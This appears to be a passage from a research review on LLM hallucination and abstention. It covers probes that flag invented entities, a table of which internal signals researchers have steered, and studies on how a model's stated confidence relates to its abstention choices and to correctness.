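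These probes have the same weakness as the classifiers in Cheang and colleagues' study. If an answer wrongly connects two real things, as in the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, it contains no invented item for the probes to flag. Obeso and colleagues call such errors the central limitation of their approach.

They also used the probe to make Llama abstain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. When the probe's score passed a threshold, a program stopped the reply and substituted "I don't know". Without this, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got under 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Because a program triggered the abstentions, the result doesn't show whether the model would use the signal on its own.

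### Which of these signals researchers have steered

| Signal | Model | Steered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known-entity and unknown-entity features (Ferrando and colleagues) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Yes, refusals changed |
| Spread of activity for famous and invented names (Brzezinka) | Bielik, Gemma 4 | No |
| Feature that predicts wrong answers (Ferrando and colleagues) | Gemma 2B IT | No |
| Question-only direction **w** (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Six models | No |
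| Invented items in long answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama 3 and others | No, a program stopped the reply |
| Whether a supplied text contains the answer (Lavi and colleagues) | Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Yes, abstention changed on all questions |
| Confidence in a multiple-choice answer (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) | Gemma 3 27B | Yes, abstention changed |

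The steered signal closest to an estimate of knowledge is the one in the last row. To find it, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain, and kept only those it answered correctly. For each question they calculated a margin:

m = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in abstaining)

The steering vector is the average activation for 25 questions with a high margin minus the average for 25 with a low margin. Adding it made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. The vectors were at most 6% of the length of the residual stream, compared with about 200% in Ferrando and colleagues' refusal experiments. This makes it much less likely that the steering worked by disrupting the model.

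The vector may represent the model's willingness to abstain as well as its confidence in the answer, because the high-margin and low-margin groups differ in both. In the high-margin group, the model gave its best answer a confidence of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27.

Later work makes this worry more concrete. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then choose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted this later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for the choice and for correctness were nearly at right angles.

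A gap of this kind isn't surprising by itself, because the choice to answer or abstain depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on facts the model may have wrong. Kumaran therefore compared the models' stated confidence with the probability they had given to their answer, and found that the probability predicted correctness better. The part of stated confidence that this probability could not account for still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64 across four models and two sets of questions) but did not predict correctness (0.49). Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence shifted its choices. That direction appears to affect mostly how readily the model commits to an answer.

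The question-only direction **w** is a better candidate for steering the model's estimate of whether it knows the answer, and the medal questions would be a good test. If **w** feeds into the decision to answer, a small push towards "wrong" should make the model decline mainly the medal questions it would otherwise get wrong, and should also lower the probability the model gives to its own answer being right.
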